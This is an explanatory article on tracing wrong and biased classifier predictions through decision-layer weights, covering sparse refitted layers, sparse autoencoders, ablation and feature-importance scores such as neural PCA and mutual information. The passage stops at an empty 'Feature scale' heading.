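# Using feature weights inside neural networks to find the causes of wrong and biased predictions

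## How a network's last layer turns features into a decision

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a website comment, one label from a fixed list. Its layers compute thousands of intermediate numbers from the input. The last layer multiplies those numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to give each label a score. The label with the highest score is the answer. Because this last step is only multiplication and addition, a person can trace a wrong answer back to the numbers that produced it. Researchers do this to look for the causes of mistakes and to find out why a model treats some groups of people or objects differently from others.

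*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes a network as two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the input into a list of features. Each feature is a number that rises when the input contains some pattern, such as fur, a chain-link fence or an insulting word. The decision layer, which is the last layer, combines the features into scores. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, passes 2,048 features to its decision layer. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that makes about two million weights. Because nobody can read that many, much of this work begins by refitting the decision layer so that each class uses only a few features.

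### Weights, activations and contributions

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class $k$ for an input $x$ as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, meaning its value on this input. For class $k$, the layer multiplies this activation by the weight $w_{kj}$. Engineers call the constant $b_k$ the bias of class $k$, though it has nothing to do with unfairness. The total $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

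A weight stays the same for every input once training ends, while an activation changes from one input to the next. Their product, $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, is the feature's contribution, the amount it adds to the logit on this input. A feature with a large weight can still contribute nothing to the logit for a particular image, because its activation on that image may be zero.

Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a bird feeder that ImageNet classifiers label "hummingbird". The table is a simplified example of such a photograph, with three features, invented numbers and no constants.

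| Feature responds to | Activation | Weight for "hummingbird" | Contribution | Weight for "bee" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Striped, furry body | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.40 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Long thin beak | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| **Logit** | | | **2.15** | | **1.75** |

The network predicts "hummingbird", with a probability of about 60% if these are the only two classes. Nearly all of the score comes from the feeder. The beak feature has the largest weight but contributes almost nothing to the mistake, because the picture contains hardly any beak-like pattern.

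The answer depends only on the gap between logits. For a mistake, the useful quantity is therefore the difference between the predicted class $p$ and the true class $t$:

$$f_p(x) - f_t(x) = \sum_j (w_{pj} - w_{tj})\,\phi_j(x) + (b_p - b_t)$$

A feature that adds 3 points to both classes has a large contribution to each and no effect on which of them wins.

A misclassification is any answer that differs from the true label. The bee photograph is a false negative for "bee" (a bee that the model missed) and a false positive for "hummingbird" (a hummingbird that was not there). Such errors can be more common for some groups than for others. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine a smile detector with a higher false negative rate for women, which means it misses a larger share of women's smiles than of men's.

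### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. For the label "hummingbird", a feature that responds to the beak is core and one that responds to a feeder is spurious. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class, so Singla and Feizi had people judge each feature against one class at a time. The judges marked 160 of the 1,160 feature-class pairs as spurious.

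Text classifiers have the same problem. In a model that flags toxic comments, a feature that responds to insults is core, and one that responds to the name of a religion is spurious. Wong and colleagues found that 27% of the words that most strongly activated the toxicity features of one such model, Toxic-BERT, were words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities that are not in themselves toxic.

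Spurious features are not always harmful. Neuhaus and colleagues call one harmful only if it is enough to produce the label when the object itself is missing. The feeder is harmful in this sense, because four different ImageNet models gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders with no bird. A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Spurious features can also help. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes a class for which the core features were misleadingly high on wrongly labelled images, and the spurious features compensated. Removing every spurious feature could therefore worsen predictions for some classes.

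### Two meanings of representational bias

In research on the inside of networks, representational bias means that a model's features tie a group or a context to an outcome, as when a feature that responds to women's names has a negative weight for "hire". Research on datasets uses the term when some part of the population is scarce in the data. Suresh and Guttag call this scarcity "representation bias" and use ImageNet as their example. About 45% of its photographs come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it does worse on some categories, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures come from Pakistan or India. From here on, the term has the first meaning, because feature weights can reveal a tie inside the model but not who is missing from the dataset.

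Researchers often confuse two related faults in a model's outputs, uneven performance across groups and predictions that depend on group membership. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that many set out to fix one fault and then worked on the other. A face recognition system that makes more errors for one group has the first fault, probably because its training data included too few examples of that group. A loan system that approves one group more often has the second, probably because group and outcome were correlated in its training data.

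A feature that encodes a group can also serve neutral purposes, so *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of race and ethnicity in language models, places bias in how a model uses such features during a decision. A model can also produce equal outputs while differing internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), paired prompts with names associated with Black or White people led to similar behaviour, but the distance between their internal representations grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last. At its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the representations.

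A model can learn to link a feature to a class when the training data contains few counterexamples. The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which a model is trained to classify as waterbirds or landbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the sizes of the dataset's four groups. Bird and background match in two groups, of 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and clash in the other two, of 184 and 56, so a model could classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

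During training, the model soon learns to classify the matching images by their background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the loss on these images then flattens out, so little pushes the model to use the bird. The 240 clashing images should correct this, but a model can memorise that few images and then get new clashing images wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the same failure in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

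Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model classified least accurately. It was 91.9% after training on balanced groups, 73.8% when bird and background matched in 95% of the training images, and 38.4% when they always matched. The same three models all scored between 93.7% and 94.7% on birds against plain grey. The models could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background. Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied the bird features, though the team found similar results on other datasets without pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly reports that the gains from a training method that protects small groups came largely from better weighting in the last layer rather than from better features.

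*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning throughout the network, not just in the last layer. Shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly lost the core one. A shortcut does not always last when few training examples contradict it. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small two-layer transformers (the type of network used in language models) never generalised when half the training examples fitted the shortcut, but did so in 77% of runs when 90% fitted it. Single-layer models showed the opposite trend.

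A network can also learn to tie a feature to a decision when data isn't scarce. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose hiring model rates women as less suitable. Collecting more data on women doesn't help, because the model learns from human ratings instead of actual qualifications, and the new data contains the same kind of ratings.

### Neurons that respond to several patterns

The feeder, body and beak features in the table each have one meaning. A real neuron, one of the 2,048 numbers that reach the decision layer of a ResNet-50, often responds to several unrelated patterns. If a neuron's value rises for both feeders and traffic lights, its weight for "hummingbird" applies to both, so the weight alone does not show which pattern raised the score.

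Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. This interference does little harm, because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small stray values. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it means that each neuron helps store several features.

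*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons can respond to several patterns even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. This mixing is a practical obstacle, whatever its cause. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that deleting individual neurons was not enough to remove a spurious feature.

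A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the vector of activations $h$ into a longer vector $z$, whose entries are the latents, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

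The reconstruction term penalises any difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals. The sparsity term adds up the sizes of the latents, which drives most of them to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Because only a few latents are active at a time, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used 49,152 latents to study the errors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

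If the SAE is applied to the features that enter the decision layer, the logit formula also applies to its latents. Latent $i$ has a column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, so its effective weight for class $k$ is the dot product $w_k \cdot d_i$, and its contribution is that weight times $z_i$. The SAE's reconstruction error adds a part of the logit that no latent explains.

The latents are one workable way to divide up the activations, and other ways may be as good. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. A latent can also fail to activate on inputs where it should. For example, a latent for words starting with S may stay at zero on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead.

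### Ablation, and what it takes to blame a feature

Ablation means replacing a feature's activation with a reference value to see how the output changes. Zero-ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. For a feature that enters the decision layer, the effect follows from the formula. Zero-ablation removes the whole contribution $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, and mean-ablation removes $w_{kj}(\phi_j(x) - \bar{\phi}_j)$, the difference between the contribution and its average. For a feature in an earlier layer, the investigator has to rerun the rest of the network.

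In the bee example, zeroing the feeder feature lowers the "hummingbird" logit from 2.15 to −0.25, which changes the prediction to "bee". Mean-ablation instead replaces the feature with its average, so the result depends on which photographs are averaged. If the average over all photographs is 0.5, the prediction still changes to "bee". If the investigator averages only over pictures taken at feeders and gets 3.5, the prediction remains "hummingbird", by 1.85 to 1.75. Zeroing has a drawback too, because some features are never near zero in ordinary use. Wong and colleagues found that, for over 30% of the ImageNet mistakes made by a network with a sparse decision layer, zeroing a single feature corrected the prediction.

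Before blaming a feature for an error, an investigator has to show what it responds to, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Singla and Feizi gave their judges five such images per feature, with heatmaps over the pixels that mattered. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. Altering the image to increase the feature's activation showed that the feature responded to the wires.

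The feature must also have contributed to this particular error. Checking this requires the feature's activation on that input and its weights for both the predicted and the true class. A large weight alone is not enough evidence, and the feature may not be a cause at all.

Finally, changing the feature has to change the outcome. Ablating the feature tests whether the error still occurs without it. Barez and colleagues also recommend activating the feature alone, to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and checking that its effects match the pattern it is supposed to represent. If ablating a "feeder" feature also changes the labels of photographs without feeders, the feature responds to something else as well.

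## Preparing a decision layer small enough to inspect

An ordinary ResNet-50 decision layer has far too many weights to read in full, and reading only the ten largest for each class can explain little of the result. Wong and colleagues therefore fitted a new layer in which most weights are exactly zero.

### Fitting the sparse layer

The feature extractor stays frozen throughout. The investigator computes the features of every training image and standardizes them by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without standardization, a penalty on large weights would mostly affect features with small values, because these need large weights to have any effect. Standardization also makes each feature's average zero, so setting a feature to zero replaces it with its average, which is called mean-ablation.

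The new weights come from the elastic net, a statistical method for fitting linear models that use few of their inputs. In its simplest form it predicts one number $y$ from the features by solving

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\,\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda R_\alpha(\beta)$$

Here $X$ holds the standardized features, with one row for each of the $N$ training examples, $\beta$ holds the weights and $\beta_0$ is the constant. The first term measures the prediction error. For classification, a loss that is low when the true class gets a high probability takes its place. The second term is the penalty:

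$$R_\alpha(\beta) = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1$$

The term $\|\beta\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the weights. It sets some weights to exactly zero, because even a tiny weight has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The term $\|\beta\|_2^2$ adds up the squares, so a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the term shrinks weights without removing them. It also tends to keep correlated features in the model together, where $\|\beta\|_1$ alone might keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Wong and colleagues used 0.99 in their timing tests, which makes the penalty almost entirely $\|\beta\|_1$.

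If $\lambda$ is high enough, every weight is zero and the model predicts from its constants alone. The solver starts at such a $\lambda$ and lowers it over 100 values to a thousandth of its initial value, initializing each fit with the previous solution. This produces a series of models called the regularization path. Features that entered the model early in the path appeared to match the class better.

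Wong and colleagues held out 10% of the training set, measured the accuracy of every model on the path on it, and chose the sparsest model whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. Existing software was too slow to compute the path at ImageNet's scale. On 50,000 images, the standard package needed nearly 13 hours on an ordinary processor, while their solver needed 33 minutes on a graphics card. Their solver computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours.

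The sparse ImageNet layer used about 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. The 5% allowance is a choice, and the loss of accuracy varies. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of places fell from 83.30% to 77.40%.

Much sparser layers lose far more accuracy unless the features change too. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, ran the 2021 solver with a limit of five features per class and got 58.0% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for their dense ResNet-50. Their own method reached 74.2% by choosing 50 features in all, assigning five to each class with a weight of 1, and then retraining the feature extractor to fit those assignments. But the retrained features differ from the original network's, so QPM is better suited to building a readable classifier than to diagnosing an existing one.

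### Why the top weights of a dense layer mislead

Wong and colleagues tested how much accuracy a layer keeps when it uses only its largest weights, and how much it keeps without them. They kept or removed the top ten features per class for images and the top five for text. The text model, a version of the language network BERT, labels sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. One of the image networks had adversarial training, meaning it learned from images altered to mislead it.

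| Model | Decision layer | All features | Top features only | Top features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | Dense | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% |
| | Sparse | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | Dense | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
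| BERT, SST sentiment | Dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| | Sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

The sentiment model provides the clearest warning. Its dense layer did little better than guessing with only its five largest weights, and lost only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy without them. Studying those five features would therefore explain almost nothing about how the model reaches its answers. One of the top three features for positive sentiment even responded to negative words.

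A dense layer can spread the same evidence over many features. For example, twenty features might all rise by the same amount when a picture contains fur, each with a weight of 0.05 for "dog". Together they would add as much to the score as a single feature with a weight of 1, but none of them would appear among the top ten weights.

The problem doesn't affect every model. The wide ResNet kept most of its accuracy with its top ten features, and the dense places model kept all of it, although its remaining features also reached 81.20% on their own. So this test is worth running on a layer before relying on its top weights. The sparse layers have an advantage in the test because keeping only ten features removes less from a class with 25 than from one with 2,048. Even so, for a few toxicity categories, the top five features in the sparse layers did no better than chance.

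### Can people predict the model from its features?

A short list of features is useful only if people can use it to predict what the model will do. Wong and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task was based on one of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, whose name was hidden from the workers. They saw pictures of five features that the layer used for the class, with their weights on a scale from 0 to 100, and chose which of three photographs best matched these patterns. The correct answer was the photograph that the model rated most likely to belong to the hidden class.

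The researchers drew the five features at random from those whose weights exceeded 5% of the class's largest weight. To keep the photographs from being too easy to tell apart, they chose one between the 90th and 95th percentiles of all test images for the hidden class, one between the 98th and 99th, and one above the 99.99th. Each kind of layer had 1,000 tasks, and up to five workers answered each task.

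The workers' combined answers were right in 63.02% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense layer, which is close to the 33.33% expected from guessing. The sparse layer also did better when the photograph the model scored highest didn't belong to the hidden class (57.33% against 30.64%). This matters for debugging because recognising the true object would not have helped in those cases.

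The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class, so five features make up a larger share of it than of a dense layer. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how much of the evidence the workers saw, as well as from how clear each feature was. The study also used the adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a sparse layer that was only 57.65% accurate. Workers might do worse with an ordinary network, whose features are harder to visualize.

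### Naming the features

If the images that activate a feature most all come from one class, they may have many things in common. Ten photographs of snorkels are likely to share water, masks and faces as well as snorkels. Wong and colleagues therefore looked for features that two classes shared, showed people the three images from each class that activated the feature most, and asked what all six had in common. People could identify a shared pattern in 20% more cases for features from the sparse layer than for those from the dense one.

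LIME explains individual predictions by estimating which parts of an input matter. It divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear model of how the output changes. Wong and colleagues applied LIME to a feature's activation instead of a class probability. For text, they averaged each word's LIME score over all validation sentences that contained it and displayed the 30 highest-scoring words as a word cloud.

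Feature visualization instead uses an optimizer to create a new image, repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the feature's activation. With an ordinary network, this tends to produce fine, noisy textures that mean little to people, even with extra penalties to suppress them. Adversarially trained networks rely more on patterns that people can see, so simple pixel adjustments produce recognisable pictures. Wong and colleagues used such networks for most of their illustrations for this reason. However, the adversarially trained network was less accurate (61.23% against 74.03%), and its features may differ from those of the network that people want to debug.

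Language models can now do much of the naming. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activated a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not. Half of the second group looked similar to the activating images, which helped GPT-4.1 make finer distinctions. Naming cost about two cents per feature. The names were sometimes wrong. In a skin lesion classifier, GPT-4.1 gave some features names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting had drawn attention to the skin around a mole.

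### Choosing between neurons and latents

Neurons take the least work to inspect, because the decision layer already uses them and no second network has to approximate them. But one neuron may respond to unrelated patterns, and making the decision layer sparse does not prevent this. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such mixed features even in models with five features per class. In a model trained on both birds and cars, for example, a single feature could be used for both bird and car classes.

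A feature that mixes several patterns can be split by grouping images that turn on similar sets of internal units when the feature activates. This perfectly separated birds from cars in every feature that had mixed them. It also made the classifier less ambiguous. When the classifier returned lists of candidate labels guaranteed to include the right one 88% of the time on ImageNet, splitting the features cut the average list to 66% of its former length.

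The more common remedy is to use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an SAE to turn 768 activations into 6,144 latents, at most eight of which could be active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Few latents need inspecting for a single input, but there are eight times as many units to name as in the original activations.

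The latents may also fail to match the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for how interpretable their latents were, close to the 0.90 scored by fully trained SAEs. Good scores for reconstruction or interpretability are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

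Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of unit more directly on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks. They fitted sparse linear probes to SAE latents and five kinds of ordinary probe to the raw activations, then used validation data to choose the best probe for each task. They chose the SAE probe for 14 tasks, but including it among the options slightly lowered average test accuracy. SAE probes also often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test inputs differed in style or language from the training inputs. The size of the SAE also matters, and its effect varies by dataset, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

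These results concern accuracy, and an investigator may accept a small loss of accuracy to get units that people can name. It seems sensible to start with neurons and train an SAE if the important ones each mix several concepts.

### Sparse layers built on named concepts

Some recent work applies the elastic net to named concepts instead of raw features. *Show and Tell* (2025) uses the 2021 solver on concepts that the model can also locate in the image, and *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its concepts from an SAE trained on CLIP. De Santis and colleagues also began with SAE latents, but a latent's name is only a guess about what it responds to, so they had GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept and trained a new layer to predict those labels from the frozen network's features. They then used the elastic net to fit a sparse classifier to the predicted concepts rather than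 to the latents themselves.

On ImageNet this classifier reached 72.18% accuracy, against 76.15% for the original network. On average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class's score. This is a looser limit than five nonzero weights per class, because the five concepts can differ between images of the same class. Labelling cost 14 cents per concept, and labelling and naming all 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost roughly $420.

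High accuracy doesn't show that such concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why even random "concepts" can work. Suppose that the network's activations $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. A random matrix $P$ then turns them into at least $m$ meaningless concept scores, $c = Pa$. The final layer can undo this step:

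$$a = U(PU)^{+}c$$

The symbol $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. Once the layer has recovered the activations, it can apply the original weights and produce the original predictions, whatever the concepts are named.

Sparsity makes this harder because the recovery generally needs many concepts at once. De Santis and colleagues replaced their concepts with random words on a dataset of 200 bird species. The real concepts gave higher accuracy when three to five contributed, but the random words did about as well when there were ten or more.

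### Checking findings on the original network

A refitted layer uses the same features as the original layer but with new weights, so the two models can fail on different images even if their overall accuracy is similar. Before explaining an error, the investigator has to confirm that the original network makes it too. Because the features are the same, the investigator can then test the suspected feature in the original layer with little extra work, by looking up its weights, computing its contributions, and ablating it.

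A weight of zero in the sparse layer is weak evidence that the original layer ignores that feature. If two features usually occur together, the elastic net may keep one and drop the other, even though the original layer uses both. The sparse layer is therefore more useful for identifying possible causes of a wrong or biased prediction than for ruling them out.

Effects can also differ in size between the sparse layer and the original. Wong and colleagues used a sparse layer to find a word that made toxic comments look harmless to a toxicity classifier. Adding the word changed the classifier's answer for 74.4% of the comments with the sparse layer, but for 62.2% with the original.

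Another option is to avoid refitting altogether. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an SAE on the features entering the decision layer of a ResNet-18 and used its latents to edit the original weights. To suppress a latent, he changed each weight $w_{ij}$ from feature $j$ to class $i$ as follows:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the latent's decoder value for feature $j$, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the edit. Features closely tied to the latent lose most of their weight, while the others barely change. Suppressing the main "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. The edit tests the original network directly, but less cleanly than ablating a single neuron, because several latents can share a feature and weakening its weights for one latent weakens them for the others.

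## Scoring which features matter to a class

A sparse decision layer still uses 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class, and an ordinary one uses 2,048. To decide which to inspect first, an investigator needs a score for how much each feature matters to the class. Researchers have used the feature's raw weight, its average contribution, how much that contribution varies from image to image, and its statistical link to the network's mistakes. These four scores can rank features differently.

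Suppose three features feed the logit for "hummingbird". The beak feature is almost equally active in every photograph of a hummingbird. The feeder feature has an activation of 4.0 in the 15% of photographs that show a feeder and zero in the others. The third feature responds to something rare and is barely active. The numbers are invented, and the highest value of each score is in bold. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far values typically are from their average.

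| Feature | Weight | Mean activation | SD of activation | Mean contribution | SD of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | **2.40** | 0.24 |
| Feeder | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 0.54 | **1.29** |
| Rare feature | **3.0** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

### Raw weight and mean contribution

The raw weight $w_{kj}$ takes the least computation of the scores, because it requires no images. It is the amount the logit of class $k$ would rise if feature $j$ rose by one unit, but it does not account for how often or how far the feature rises. The rare feature therefore ranks first in the example, although it adds only 0.15 to the logit on average.

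Singla and Feizi corrected for this by multiplying the weight by the feature's average activation. They call the result neural feature importance:

$$IV_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_{kj}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}_{kj}$ is the average activation of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $k$. Singla and Feizi inspected the five highest-scoring features in each of 232 ImageNet classes, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes. Five may be too few, since Singla and Feizi found more spurious features ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three.

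This score suits features that a class uses all the time, such as the beak. Because it is an average, it can understate a feature that matters greatly to a few images. When a feeder is present, it contributes 3.6 points to the logit, more than the beak does. Its average contribution over all the photographs is only 0.54, because most of them have no feeder.

The score measures a feature's contribution to a single class's logit, so it doesn't show whether the feature favours that class over others. To study why the network confuses two classes, an investigator can replace $w_{kj}$ with the difference between their weights.

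### Variation within a class: neural PCA

The standard deviation of a feature's contribution is the size of its weight times the standard deviation of its activation. It is better than the mean contribution at revealing features that matter to a minority of images. If a feature contributes $c$ points in a share $p$ of the images and nothing in the rest, its mean contribution is $cp$ and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The standard deviation is larger than the mean whenever the feature appears in fewer than half of the images. If only 1% of the hummingbird photographs showed a feeder, the feeder's mean contribution would be 0.04, but its standard deviation would be 0.36, still above the beak's 0.24.

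Several neurons may respond to the same feeder, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons whose contributions vary together. Their method, class-wise neural PCA, applies principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data varies. It starts by listing the contributions for an image as a vector:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each activation by its own weight, so the products and the constant $b_k$ add up to the logit.

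The investigator averages $\psi_k(x)$ over the set $I_k$ of training images labelled $k$, calls this average $\bar{\psi}_k$, and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\psi}_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\psi}_k\big)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of $C$ measures how much each contribution varies, and the other entries measure how pairs of contributions vary together. The eigenvectors of $C$, written $v_1, \ldots, v_D$, are perpendicular directions of length 1. The contributions vary most along $v_1$, then along $v_2$, and so on. Together these directions cover the whole space, so they can express any image's departure from the average exactly:

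$$\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} t_l(x)\,v_l, \qquad t_l(x) = v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k\big)$$

The number $t_l(x)$ measures how far the image departs from the average in direction $v_l$. Adding up the entries on both sides splits the logit into the class's average logit, $\bar{f}_k$, and one part per component:

$$f_k(x) = \bar{f}_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = t_l(x)\sum_{j=1}^{D} v_{lj}$$

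Here $v_{lj}$ is entry $j$ of $v_l$. Because $\bar{f}_k$ is the same for every image, the values $\alpha_l(x)$ account for all the differences in the logit between images.

If the three features in the example vary independently, each forms its own component. The feeder component adds 3.06 to the average "hummingbird" logit when a feeder is present and subtracts 0.54 when there is none. It accounts for about 95% of the logit's variance among hummingbird photographs.

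Variance alone is not enough to choose components, because a component can vary greatly and still have no effect on the logit. If the entries of $v_l$ sum to zero, the contributions cancel out and $\alpha_l$ is always zero. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class and used feature visualization, starting from a plain grey image, to generate an image with a high $\alpha_l$ for each. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. This favours components that can produce the label on their own. A person then needed about 45 seconds to check the ten components for one class.

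Neuhaus and colleagues also compared the two methods on the network that Singla and Feizi used. For "hummingbird", the five neurons with the highest mean contributions all responded to similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder. Neural PCA did reveal it, partly because its components are perpendicular and so tend to pick out different groups of images.

However, neural PCA can't detect a feature whose contribution never changes within the class. If every hummingbird photograph in the training set showed the same feeder, the feeder's 3.6 points would be included in the average logit $\bar{f}_k$ and no component would represent it. Ranking features by mean contribution would put the feeder first. Computing both scores is therefore useful, because a feature present in every example of a class is an especially easy shortcut to learn.

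### Mutual information with the network's errors

None of these scores takes account of whether the network was right. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, instead scored each feature by its mutual information with failure, meaning how much the feature's value reveals about whether the network makes a mistake:

$$I(\phi_j; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \phi_j)$$

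Here $E$ is 1 if the network misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. $H(E)$ is the entropy of $E$, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $H(E \mid \phi_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature's value is known. If the network makes mistakes on a share $p$ of the images, then

$$H(E) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose the network is given 1,000 hummingbird photographs and misses 20% of the 850 without a feeder and 2% of the 150 with one. The uncertainty about whether it will miss a photograph is 0.66 bits. Knowing whether there is a feeder reduces this to 0.63 bits, so the feeder's score is 0.03.

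Singla and colleagues calculated the scores separately for images with a given true label, to study false negatives, and for images with a given predicted label, to study false positives. They kept the 20 highest-scoring features in each group and used them to build decision trees that describe the errors. Reliable estimates require many images, so they used ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, rather than its validation set, which has 50.

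The score has no sign, so it can be high either because a feature's presence accompanies errors or because its absence does. For example, a ResNet-50 missed purses more often when no buckle was visible. Because the score doesn't use the decision layer's weights, Singla and colleagues could take their features from a separate, adversarially trained network that was easier to visualize. But a high score then shows only that a pattern in the images accompanies errors, and the network under study may not use that pattern.

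Singla and Feizi object that the score can miss a spurious feature that leads to correct predictions. If the network in the example identified all 1,000 hummingbirds correctly, $H(E)$ would be zero. Mutual information can't exceed $H(E)$, so every feature would score zero, even though the feeder still added 3.6 points to 150 of the logits. The dependence might become apparent only after deployment, when the network labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". Mutual information therefore helps explain mistakes that have already appeared in the data, while the mean and the variation of contributions can reveal a dependence before it causes mistakes.

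### Feature scale

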